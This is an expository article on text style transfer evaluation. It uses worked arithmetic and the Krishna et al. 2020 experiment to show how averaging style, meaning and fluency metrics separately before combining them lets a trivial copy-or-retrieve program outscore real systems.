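# Why averaging evaluation metrics separately lets trivial systems outscore real ones

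## Judging a rewritten sentence on several criteria

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style, such as formal or Shakespearean English, while keeping its meaning. Researchers judge the rewrites on several criteria, and many want a single score to rank systems. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) found a serious flaw in one way of computing that score. They built a program that either copies its input or returns a random sentence in the target style. The program never rewrites anything, yet it scored above two published systems on a standard dataset of formal and informal sentences. The flaw comes from averaging each criterion over all the sentences before combining the criteria, and it can appear in any test where a good output has to meet several conditions at once.

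### The task

Krishna and colleagues' system rewrote the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" as "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?" The vocabulary and grammar changed, but the question is roughly the same. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, lists practical uses for such a system: making an email more polite, hiding who wrote a post in a heated political discussion, or adjusting a passage to a pupil's reading level.

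Researchers disagree about what counts as style. Much of the early work turned negative Yelp restaurant reviews into positive ones, which changes what the reviews assert. Krishna and colleagues call this attribute transfer and leave it out of their experiments, because they require a rewrite to paraphrase its input.

Few datasets contain the same content written in two styles, so researchers often have no correct rewrite to compare an output against. Paying people to read thousands of outputs is expensive. For these reasons, most of the field's scores come from automatic metrics.

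### Why one criterion is not enough

The first papers on the task used a single automatic metric, the share of outputs that reached the target style. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, showed the problem with this by tracking one system during training. The system had to turn a complaint about a host who walked the guests to their table "and left without a word" into a positive sentence. After half a pass through the training data, it produced "the food is the best and the food is the". Style accuracy at that point was 0.87, and similarity to the original was 0.65. After seven and a half passes, the output was still clumsy but was about the host again. Similarity had risen to 0.81, while style accuracy had fallen to 0.58. Selecting a version by style accuracy alone would therefore have favored the earlier one,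 even though its output was gibberish about food.

The field has since settled on three criteria, which Krishna and colleagues abbreviate as ACC (the output has the target style), SIM (it keeps the meaning) and FL (it is fluent). If an evaluation drops any one of them, a bad system can score well. A Shakespeare system that outputs "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" for every input does well on ACC and FL. A system that returns its input unchanged does well on SIM and FL. Without FL, a rewrite can keep the content and still be unreadable. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) gives the example of an output that keeps repeating the word "the".

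### How researchers measure each criterion

ACC is the percentage of outputs that a style classifier assigns to the target style. The classifier is a program trained to predict a sentence's style. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier papers and found that 14 used a small neural network as the classifier. They replaced it with RoBERTa-large, a much larger pretrained language model. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.4% of the Shakespeare test sentences correctly, compared with 83.5% for the small network, but it still got about one in ten wrong.

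SIM has two main families of metrics. The older one counts shared words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference. Of the 23 surveyed papers, 15 used BLEU or something like it, although it penalises systems for changing words, which they have to do to change style. The newer family uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For sentence embeddings, Pang and Gimpel averaged the embeddings of the words, giving rare words more weight. Krishna and colleagues used a model trained to judge similarity.

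Papers also differ in whether they compare the output with the original input or with a reference. An unchanged copy always gets full marks against the input, but it loses some against a reference. The loss is often small, because a person who makes a sentence more formal may leave most of it unchanged. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) points out that there is still no agreed metric for this criterion.

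Fluency received the least attention. Only 10 of the 23 papers measured it, and nine of those used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely words. Lower is better, but the scale has no upper limit, and an unnatural string of common words can score well. Krishna and colleagues instead used a classifier that labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, trained on sentences that people had judged as grammatical or not. It classified 89.7% of the human-written references in the formality dataset as acceptable, and 79.1% of those in the Shakespeare dataset.

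Later work mostly uses the same criteria but measures them with newer tools. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) keep all three criteria and also use large language models, GPT-4 and Llama, to rate each output on a scale. In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) report style classifier and BLEU scores but no separate fluency metric.

### Why the criteria pull against each other

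A system cannot change the style of a sentence without changing words or word order, and each change can lose some meaning or break the grammar. Pang reports that all three pairs of criteria are inversely correlated, so a system that gains on one tends to lose on another.

The effect also appears within a single system when a researcher changes one setting. Krishna and colleagues' system can either always choose the most probable next word or draw at random from a wider set of probable words. On the formality dataset, moving from the first setting to the widest one they tried raised ACC from 67.7 to 76.8 but lowered SIM from 72.5 to 62.9 and FL from 90.4 to 77.4. Liu and Koehn found a similar trade-off when they translated each input into another language and back before rewriting it, which removes much of the original style. Across all four of their datasets, style accuracy rose by between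 0.010 and 0.111, and BLEU fell by between 0.30 and 2.45 points.

The trade-off has exceptions. On the formality and Shakespeare datasets, the best versions of Liu and Koehn's system beat both baselines on style accuracy and on BLEU, so a better system can improve on both metrics at once. But because the metrics tend to trade off, a higher score on one of them is not enough in practice to show progress.

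### Why researchers still want one number

Training produces many versions of a system, and somebody has to choose one. Pang and Gimpel found that the final version typically had poor style accuracy, while earlier versions were much better on the three metrics taken together. If one version is better on style and another on meaning, combining the metrics into a single score makes it possible to rank them, and a program can do this automatically for hundreds of versions.

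The same difficulty arises in comparing finished systems. In *HyperStyler* (2026), human judges rated several systems that imitate a particular author. One of them, ParaGuide, had the best score for preserving content, 1.20, but only 0.44 for style. The paper's own system scored 1.15 and 0.61. The paper rescales the content score and then ranks the systems by geometric mean, the k-th root of the product of k numbers. ParaGuide gets 0.34 and the paper's system gets 0.46. The geometric mean is popular because it penalizes uneven scores. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, and a single zero makes the result zero.

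In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public tables that rank language models by benchmark score. Nearly all of them distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide anyway. Those who work on language processing also felt pressure to compare their work with the current top scorer. The sample was small and recruited through one university department and its contacts, and seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. Still, the study suggests why a flawed summary score can do damage even when everyone knows it is crude.

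### Two orders of averaging

A test set contains many sentences, and each output has several scores. To get one number, a researcher has to average over the sentences and combine the criteria, and the order of these two steps affects the result.

Suppose a system has to turn two modern sentences into Shakespearean English. For the first, it returns "Wherefore art thou Romeo?", which is unrelated to the input. It returns the second unchanged. With idealised scores of 0 and 1, the results are as follows.

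| Output | ACC | SIM | FL | Geometric mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Shakespeare line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unchanged copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Corpus-level aggregation averages each metric over the whole test set and then combines the averages. The column averages here are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. Sentence-level aggregation reverses the order, combining the metrics on each output and then averaging over the test set. Each row contains a zero, so each output scores 0, and so does the system.

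Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers and found that only 5 combined the criteria into one number. Three reported an absolute score from sentence-level aggregation, all using a procedure designed for human ratings.

In the wider literature, "corpus-level BLEU" refers to a way of computing one metric, not a way of combining several criteria. The program adds up the matching word sequences across the whole test set and calculates a single score from the totals. The alternative is to compute BLEU for each sentence and average the results. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) describes both methods, uses the term "corpus-level aggregation" for the first, and notes that the first is the default in SacreBLEU, a widely used tool.

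The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a simplified version counts only single words, and one output has ten words, nine of which occur in its reference, while another has two words, neither of which does. Pooling the counts gives 9 out of 12, or 0.75, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 0.45. Pooling gives long sentences more weight, but that is separate from whether one output satisfies every criterion.

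### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark score becomes a worse guide to the underlying ability once people optimise their systems for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including training on data that contains the test questions, publishing only the favourable results, and tuning a system to the tastes of the people who rate it.

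A style-transfer system can be trained directly on the metric used to evaluate it. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to imitate an author by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out rewrites and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward for each rewrite is the geometric mean of a style score and a meaning score, the same quantity that the evaluation reports. As a check, *AuthorMix* also scores the finished system with a second style model and a second similarity model that were never used in training. If the two sets of scores agree, the system has probably learned more than the quirks of the first set of models.

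However, a second set of scorers does not fix the problem of combining scores in the wrong order. A system that outputs the same line of Shakespeare for every input will score well on any competent style classifier, and one that copies its input unchanged will score well on any measure of similarity to the input. Even if each metric scores every sentence correctly, averaging the metrics separately can give a high total to a system that never produced an acceptable rewrite.

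## How separate averages hide failure: the arithmetic

Suppose two systems rewrite the same ten sentences, and each output either passes or fails on ACC and on SIM. The real system reaches the target style on five sentences and keeps the meaning on four of those five. It fails both tests on the other five. The degenerate system returns a stock line in the target style for sentences 1 to 5 and copies sentences 6 to 10 unchanged.

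| Sentences | Real system, ACC | Real system, SIM | Degenerate system, ACC | Degenerate system, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 6 to 10 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real system's geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.447. The degenerate system's geometric mean is 0.5, so corpus-level aggregation ranks it first, even though it produced no good outputs and the real system produced four.

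Averaging each metric separately discards information about which outputs passed. If the real system's ACC results stay fixed, its four SIM passes can be placed on the ten sentences in 210 ways, all with a geometric mean of 0.447. In 5 of them, all four passes land on outputs that have the right style. In 100, two do, and in another 5, none does.

### The missing covariance

Write a and s for the ACC and SIM scores of a single output, and A and S for their averages over the test set. The covariance of the two metrics, cov(a, s), is the average of (a − A)(s − S). It is positive if outputs that do well on one metric tend to do well on the other, and negative if they tend to do badly on it. Multiplying out the brackets gives as − aS − As + AS. The average of that expression is the average of as, minus AS. Therefore:

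average of (a × s) = A × S + cov(a, s)

With pass-or-fail scores, a × s equals 1 only if the output passes both tests, so the average of a × s on the left side is the share of good outputs. For the real system, the product of the averages is 0.20 and the covariance is +0.20, which add up to 0.40. For the degenerate system, the product is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, which add up to 0.

Corpus-level aggregation uses A and S and discards the covariance. This would not affect the ranking if every system had the same covariance, but the covariance differs widely between systems. On the formality dataset, multiplying the three averages gives about 0.20 for both Krishna and colleagues' copy-or-retrieve system and one published system. Averaging the per-sentence products gives 0.07 for the copy-or-retrieve system and 0.20 for the published one.

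This covariance is computed across one system's outputs, whereas the trade-off between criteria that researchers see when they compare systems is a relation between the systems' averages. The covariance may well be positive, for instance if some inputs are so hard that the system fails every test on them.

With three metrics, averaging each one separately omits more terms. If f is the fluency score of an output and F is the average of f over all outputs, the average of a × s × f equals A × S × F plus four corrections. Each of the first three is the covariance of two metrics times the average of the third. The fourth is the average of (a − A)(s − S)(f − F), which depends on all three metrics at once.

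### Other ways of combining the averages

The degenerate system still ranks first if the geometric mean is replaced with the harmonic mean or the minimum, so the geometric mean is not the cause of the problem. The harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalizes uneven scores more heavily, and the minimum uses only the worst average.

| Formula applied to the averages | Real system | Degenerate system |
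|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The two systems have the same average ACC, and the degenerate system has the higher average SIM. Any formula that never lowers a system's score when one of its averages rises will therefore score the degenerate system at least as high as the other, whatever weights it gives the two averages.

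A more complex formula cannot help either. Imagine a third system that passes both tests on sentences 1 to 5 and fails both on the rest. Its averages are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the degenerate system's, but half of its outputs are good. Any function of the averages, even a neural network trained on human judgments, must give these two systems the same score.

Researchers have nevertheless tried several formulas for combining the averages. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) reports both the geometric and the harmonic mean of style accuracy and BLEU. Its human evaluation was stricter, counting a rewrite as successful only if it scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on all three criteria. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey, computes both means over style accuracy, two measures of content preservation and the inverse of perplexity, on the grounds that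 different averaging methods reflect different priorities. The choice of mean does reflect priorities, but only among the averages.

*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) still averages its metrics separately. It describes a method for making a language model answer questions in a given style without becoming less truthful. Its style score is the product of three averages, for style accuracy, similarity and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the style score and the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. It would be the same whether the truthful answers were the ones in the right style or the ones in the wrong style.

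Pang and Gimpel learned part of their formula from human preferences. They subtract a threshold from each score, replace negative results with zero, and take the cube root of the product. On a scale of 0 to 100, the thresholds are 63 for style accuracy and 71 for similarity. The fluency term is largest at a perplexity of 30 and shrinks on either side, so an abnormally low perplexity also lowers the score. Annotators compared pairs of rewritten sentences, and the formula matched their preference on 258 of 300 pairs (86%).

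That test applied the formula to individual sentences, but the published scores for whole systems are calculated from averages. On the Yelp reviews, the older system that Pang and Gimpel set out to improve had a style accuracy of 81.8, a similarity of 71.9 and a perplexity of 37.3. These give terms of 18.8, 0.9 and 59.7, and the cube root of their product is 10.0, the score in the paper. Averaging each metric separately removes the covariance between them before the formula is applied, so the formula's agreement with people about sentences doesn't guarantee that it ranks systems correctly.

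Pang later raised a separate objection to the geometric mean, which gives equal percentage changes equal weight. Style accuracy might range from 0.4 to 0.6 on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another, so the same percentage change does not mean the same thing on both. Rescaling each metric can address that problem, but it cannot recover which outputs passed.

The corpus-level geometric mean can err only upward, because it is never lower than the average of the outputs' own geometric means. For two metrics this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the same holds for any number of metrics. In the ten-sentence example, the real system gets 0.447 at corpus level, while its outputs average 0.4. The degenerate system gets 0.5, while its outputs average 0. Its score is inflated more, which reverses the ranking.

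With the arithmetic mean, averaging over metrics first gives the same score as averaging over outputs first. Each of the degenerate system's outputs passes one of the two tests and earns 0.5, so the system gets 0.5 either way. Combining the metrics on each output therefore helps only if failing one test lowers an output's score by more than that test's weight in the average.

### The best mixture of copying and retrieving

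Suppose a trivial program copies the input with a chosen probability p and otherwise returns a fluent, unrelated sentence in the target style. In the ideal case, a copy passes SIM and fails ACC, an unrelated sentence does the opposite, and both are fluent. Over a large test set, ACC is 1 − p, SIM is p and FL is 1.

The geometric mean is the cube root of p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the geometric mean is highest, at 0.63, when p is 1/2, as in the earlier two-sentence example. Yet no output passes all three tests, whatever the value of p. The covariance of ACC and SIM is −p(1 − p), which exactly cancels the product of their averages.

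The program does not need a carefully tuned p. Its geometric mean is still 0.59 at p = 0.3 or p = 0.7. The harmonic mean and the minimum also peak at p = 1/2, with values of 0.6 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 2/3 for every p, so even a system that only copies scores 2/3.

A real system can easily score below 0.63. If it rewrites 60% of the sentences perfectly and fails all three tests on the other 40%, each of its averages is 0.60, and so is their geometric mean. The mixture scores higher, even though none of its rewrites is acceptable.

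Real metrics often give the mixture a higher score than this idealised calculation does, because a similarity metric usually scores an unrelated sentence above zero. If that score is b, the mixture's SIM is p + (1 − p)b, and for b below 0.5 the best p is (1 − 2b) / (2(1 − b)). With b = 0.2, the program should copy 37.5% of the time, and its geometric mean rises to 0.68. Krishna and colleagues tuned p on separate validation data and chose 0.4 for the formality dataset and 0.5 for Shakespeare, close to the idealised value of 1/2.

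The trick can still pass thresholds on ACC and SIM if the similarity metric gives unrelated sentences high scores. In the ideal mixture, ACC and SIM add up to 1, so they cannot exceed both 0.63 and 0.71, the thresholds that Pang and Gimpel learned. But their similarity metric gave 0.65 even when the system was writing gibberish about food. If every unrelated sentence gets 0.65 and the program copies 27% of the time, its ACC is 0.73 and its SIM is about 0.74, both above the thresholds.

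Its outputs are all human-written sentences, so their perplexity should be close to 27.4, the perplexity of the Yelp development set under Pang and Gimpel's language model. The learned formula then gives a score of about 13, compared with 10.0 for the older system. This score is only a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes a perfect style classifier and estimates the credit given to unrelated sentences from a single point in training. The margin is still wide enough to show that the thresholds do not reliably exclude such a system.

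### More criteria make the problem worse

The mixture never fails FL. Spreading the failures over all three criteria would raise its geometric mean further. If one third of the outputs had only the wrong style, one third only the wrong meaning and one third only broken grammar, every average would be 2/3. The geometric mean would also be 2/3, compared with 0.63 for the mixture.

The same construction works for any number of criteria, k. If each output fails exactly one criterion and the failures are spread equally across the criteria, no output is acceptable, but every criterion has a pass rate of (k − 1)/k. That is 0.8 for five criteria, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Because the pass rates are equal, all the usual means and the minimum give this same value.

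A system with no acceptable outputs can get a geometric mean of at most (k − 1)/k. Each of its outputs fails at least one of the k criteria, so the k averages add up to at most k − 1, and their arithmetic mean is at most (k − 1)/k. The geometric mean has the same bound because it never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. This bound approaches 1 as k grows.

Adding criteria that are easy to pass also raises a degenerate system's score. In the copy-or-retrieve mixture, outputs fail only on ACC or SIM. If a researcher adds seven more criteria that both kinds of output always pass, such as correct spelling or a suitable length, the geometric mean of the ten averages rises from 0.63 to 0.87, even though the outputs have not changed.

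Ten averages of 0.9 could also come from a good system. If the system fails all ten criteria on the same outputs, 90% of its outputs are acceptable. If the criteria fail independently of one another, about 35% are (0.9^10). The averages are the same in both cases as when no output is acceptable, so a reader can't tell the three apart from the averages alone.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the EU's AI Act, reports both "loose" and "strict" correctness. Each question has its own list of correctness criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. Loose correctness is the percentage of individual criteria met, and strict correctness is the percentage of questions on which the answer meets all of them. An assistant that misses one of five criteria on every question would get 80% for loose correctness and 0% for strict.

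### The limits that averages do set

Separate averages still limit the share of outputs that can pass both tests. Suppose 95% of outputs pass ACC and 90% pass SIM. Then 5% fail ACC and 10% fail SIM, so at most 15% fail either test, and at least 85% pass both. At most 90% can pass both, because only 90% pass SIM.

For k criteria, add up the failure rates. An output that fails several criteria appears several times in the sum, so the share of outputs with at least one failure is no larger than the sum. If the pass rates are A₁ to Aₖ, their failure rates add up to k − (A₁ + … + Aₖ). Joint success therefore satisfies

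max(0, A₁ + … + Aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ min(A₁, …, Aₖ)

In probability theory, these limits are called the Fréchet inequalities. They apply here because a pass rate is the probability that an output drawn at random from the test set passes. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Kreinovich and Baral, 2016) gives the same derivation and adds that every value between the two limits can occur. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) credits the inequalities to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet and describes them as sharp, meaning that no narrower limits are possible from the separate probabilities alone.

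| Averages | Lowest possible joint success | Highest possible joint success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 (the real system) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the degenerate system) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three criteria at 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Ten criteria at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ten criteria at 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ten criteria at 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

In the ten-sentence example, the real system reaches its upper limit and the degenerate system is at its lower limit. With k criteria, the averages guarantee at least one good output only if they add up to more than k − 1. To guarantee that half of the outputs are good, k equal averages must each be at least 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.75 for two criteria, about 0.83 for three and 0.95 for ten. High averages can be good evidence of joint success, but they must be higher when there are more criteria.

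*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* reports that, on Chinese questions with the classical novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* as the target style, 51.4% of its method's answers were truthful and 77.8% were informative. From these two averages alone, the share of answers that were both could be anywhere from 29.2% to 51.4%. The paper also measured this share directly and found that it was 50.0%, so nearly all of the truthful answers were also informative.

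### Scores between 0 and 1

SIM is usually a graded score rather than a pass or fail. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the same limits apply when we multiply each output's scores together and average the products across outputs. Multiplying a score by others in that range cannot increase it, so each output's product is at most its lowest score, and the average product is at most the smallest of the metrics' separate averages.

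For the lower limit with two scores x and y, neither 1 − x nor 1 − y is negative, so their product, 1 − x − y + xy, is not negative either. Therefore xy is at least x + y − 1. Applying the same step to xy and a third score z shows that xyz is at least xy + z − 1, and so at least x + y + z − 2. Each further score adds its own value to the bound and subtracts 1. Averaging the bound over all the outputs gives the lower Fréchet limit again, and the average product cannot fall below zero.

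Perplexity has no upper limit and a cosine can be negative, so a researcher has to rescale both to meet the range condition before using the inequalities. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* converts perplexity to 1/(1 + log perplexity), which stays between 0 and 1.

### Correlations between pairs of metrics

A paper could report the correlation between each pair of metrics alongside the averages. These figures determine the share of outputs that pass every criterion when there are two pass-or-fail criteria, but not when there are three or more.

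Suppose that, of four outputs, one fails only ACC, one fails only SIM, one fails only FL, and one fails all three. Each criterion has a pass rate of 1/2. Any two criteria pass together on one output in four, as independence predicts, so all three covariances are zero. Yet no output passes all three criteria. The term that depends on all three metrics at once is −1/8, which cancels the product of the averages, 1/8.

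A system can have a high pass rate on every criterion and still never pass all of them on the same output. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) examines events of which any two are independent. Pairwise independence can raise the lower Fréchet limit on the probability that all the events occur together. But for k events with equal probabilities, the limit remains zero as long as each probability is at most (k − 2)/(k − 1). For ten criteria, that is 8/9, or about 0.89.

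A test set of 81 outputs can reach this value. For each of the ten criteria, let eight outputs fail that criterion and no other, and let the last output fail all ten. Each criterion is then failed by nine outputs and passed by 72, a pass rate of 8/9. For any two criteria, one output in 81 fails both, the same rate as if the criteria were independent. A table of averages and pairwise correlations would show ten pass rates of 89% and no correlation between any two criteria, although every output fails at least one.

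## The 2020 experiment: a system that copies or retrieves at random

The degenerate systems described so far were idealised, but Krishna and colleagues built one and scored it alongside two published systems, using real sentences and imperfect metrics.

### Datasets and systems

The formality dataset has about 105,000 sentences in formal or informal English. The informal ones contain more misspellings, odd punctuation and abbreviations such as "u" for "you". The Shakespeare dataset has 37,000 training sentences from the plays and modern versions of them. Both datasets include human rewrites, which Krishna and colleagues kept for evaluation. SIM therefore measures how close an output is to a human rewrite rather than to the input.

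*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the two rival systems, UNMT (unsupervised neural machine translation). UNMT learns to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words and to recover a sentence from its own rewrite in the other style. The other system, DLSM (deep latent sequence model), comes from *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It assumes that every sentence has an unseen counterpart in the other style, and it uses a language model of each style to keep the counterparts plausible. At the time, DLSM had the best published results on both datasets.

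Krishna and colleagues' own system is STRAP, short for style transfer via paraphrasing. One model paraphrases the input, which removes much of the original style. A second model, trained to turn such paraphrases back into sentences in the target style, then rewrites the result. Both models are versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The copy-or-retrieve system needs no training. It copies the input with probability p and otherwise outputs a random sentence from the target-style corpus, with p set to 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for Shakespeare. Krishna and colleagues also scored the human references and a system that only copies.

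### Two scores for the same outputs

The corpus-level score is the geometric mean (GM) of the average ACC, SIM and FL. Krishna and colleagues proposed replacing it with a joint score, J. For a test set of N sentences,

J = (1/N) × the sum over all sentences x of ACC(x) × SIM(x) × FL(x)

ACC(x) is 1 if the style classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 otherwise. FL(x) is 1 if the fluency classifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. An output receives its similarity score if it passes both tests and 0 if it fails either.

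GM includes a cube root and J does not, so J is much lower than GM even for a system whose failures are unrelated. The tables below therefore also include the plain product of the three averages, calculated from the published values. Comparing J with this product isolates the effect of the order of averaging. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

**Formality**

| System | ACC | SIM | FL | GM | Product of averages | J |
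|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Copy-or-retrieve | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| References | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

**Shakespeare**

| System | ACC | SIM | FL | GM | Product of averages | J |
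|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 9.6 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Copy-or-retrieve | 49.9 | 34.9 | 78.9 | 51.6 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| UNMT | 70.5 | 37.5 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| DLSM | 71.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 71.7 | 56.4 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| References | 90.4 | 100 | 79.1 | 89.4 | 71.5 | 70.5 |

On the formality dataset, GM ranks the copy-or-retrieve system above both published systems. On Shakespeare, GM ranks it above UNMT but below DLSM. J scores it far below both systems on each dataset. GM and J rank the three trained systems in the same order, so on these datasets the choice of score affects only where the trivial systems rank.

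### Why the trivial system did so well

UNMT and DLSM beat the copy-or-retrieve system on both ACC and SIM, on both datasets. The copy-or-retrieve system makes up for this on FL. People wrote all of its outputs, and on the formality dataset the fluency classifier accepted 89.1% of them, compared with 52.5% of UNMT's. Without FL, the geometric mean of ACC and SIM on that dataset is 47.9 for the copy-or-retrieve system, 62.1 for UNMT and 61.0 for DLSM, and no other value of p would close that gap.

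Copying every input gives a GM of 33.3, and retrieving a random sentence every time would give about 46, even though the text is fluent in both cases. Choosing between the two at random reaches 58.9 only because the system then fails ACC on some sentences and SIM on others.

Each half of the program is hard to beat on the criterion it satisfies. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) includes two similar baselines, one that returns the input and one that returns the example text whose style the system should imitate. Both were always on the Pareto frontier of meaning and style: no other system did at least as well on both criteria and better on one. A program that switches between two such baselines at random can reach any point on the straight line between them. Plotting the averages instead of combining them therefore doesn't fully solve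 the problem, since a real system could still fall below that line. On the formality dataset, however, UNMT and DLSM are well above it. A mixture with UNMT's ACC of 78.5 would have a SIM of about 24, compared with 49.1 for UNMT.

### Why its joint score is not zero

The real program has a J of 7.3 on formality, while the ideal mixture has a J of zero. The copy system's results show how copied sentences score, so the program's published averages can be split into the contributions of copied and retrieved sentences. Copies make up 40% of the outputs and have an average ACC of 5.2, so they contribute 2.1 points to the total of 58.9. Retrieved sentences make up the other 60% and contribute the remaining 56.8 points, so their average ACC must be 94.7. The same calculation gives the rest of the row.

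| Formality outputs | ACC | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, 40% | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Retrieved, 60% (calculated) | 94.7 | 11.4 | 89.6 | 9.4 |
| All | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 7.3 |

The style classifier labels 94.8% of genuine formality test sentences correctly, so sentences drawn at random from the target style should score about 94.8%. The calculated ACC agrees with this.

The classifier's errors also explain the 5.2 for copies. A copied sentence counts as a successful transfer only if the classifier misclassifies its style, which happens for 5.2% of the test sentences. Those copies have a high SIM and contribute 1.7 points to the system's J. The other 5.6 points come from retrieved sentences, which are unrelated to the input but still get an average of about 11 out of 100 from the similarity model.

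On Shakespeare, by contrast, retrieved sentences have a calculated SIM of only about 3, and copies supply 3.6 of the 4.1 points. This is why J ranks pure copying above the mixture on that dataset. In both cases, the remaining credit comes from metric errors, which no aggregation method can remove.

### Whether the published systems had exploited the flaw

The copy-or-retrieve system and UNMT have almost the same GM on formality, but the last two columns of the table suggest that UNMT did not get its score by succeeding on different criteria in different sentences, as the copy-or-retrieve system did. J is 13 points below the product of the averages for the copy-or-retrieve system, but only 0.2 below it for UNMT and 1.4 below it for DLSM. On Shakespeare, J is slightly higher than the product for both UNMT and DLSM. These two systems meet all three criteria in the same sentence about as often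 as they would if the criteria were independent.

In a typical failure, UNMT tries to modernise a sentence and loses its meaning, which is quite different from copying the sentence or returning a stock line. In an example from He and colleagues, UNMT turned "Send thy man away" into "Send an excellent word", while DLSM produced "Send your man away".

No one had selected these systems by their geometric mean. Subramanian et al. set minimum levels for style and content, then had people rate the few versions that passed. He et al. chose versions by their training objectives on validation data. Both papers report accuracy, BLEU and perplexity separately, with no overall score. The experiment therefore exposed a weakness in the geometric mean, but it did not show that researchers had exploited that weakness in published work.

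A reader with only the three averages could not be certain that STRAP had a higher J than the trivial copy-or-retrieve system, because the possible ranges of J overlap. By the Fréchet limits, STRAP's averages on formality are compatible with any J from 30.6 to 67.7. If no similarity score is negative, UNMT's J could be anywhere from 0 to 49.1 and the copy-or-retrieve system's anywhere from 0 to 38.9.

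On a harder task, the order of averaging mattered for real systems too. Krishna and colleagues collected 15 million sentences in eleven styles and trained UNMT, DLSM and STRAP to convert between two of them, Shakespeare and tweets. The product of DLSM's averages is 4.2, but its J is 2.0. UNMT drops from 6.0 to 4.4, and the best version of STRAP from 16.1 to 13.9. Krishna and colleagues noticed that UNMT and DLSM often ignored the input and produced arbitrary features of the target style. The retrieving half of the trivial program does something similar, though neither system was designed to raise a score that way.

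### The human evaluation

Krishna and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the outputs. For each system and dataset, three workers compared 150 outputs with their inputs. They gave 0 to an output that did not paraphrase the input, 1 to an ungrammatical paraphrase and 2 to a grammatical one. The researchers used the majority rating and collected more ratings if all three workers disagreed. They automatically gave exact copies a 2 because ACC would penalise them.

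ACC, the style score, still came from the classifier, because untrained workers may not know the styles well enough to judge them. The joint score is therefore the share of outputs that the classifier accepted and the workers rated 2.

| System | Formality: paraphrase | Formality: joint score | Shakespeare: paraphrase | Shakespeare: joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNMT | 22.7% | 7.3% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
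| DLSM | 24.0% | 10.0% | 37.3% | 9.3% |
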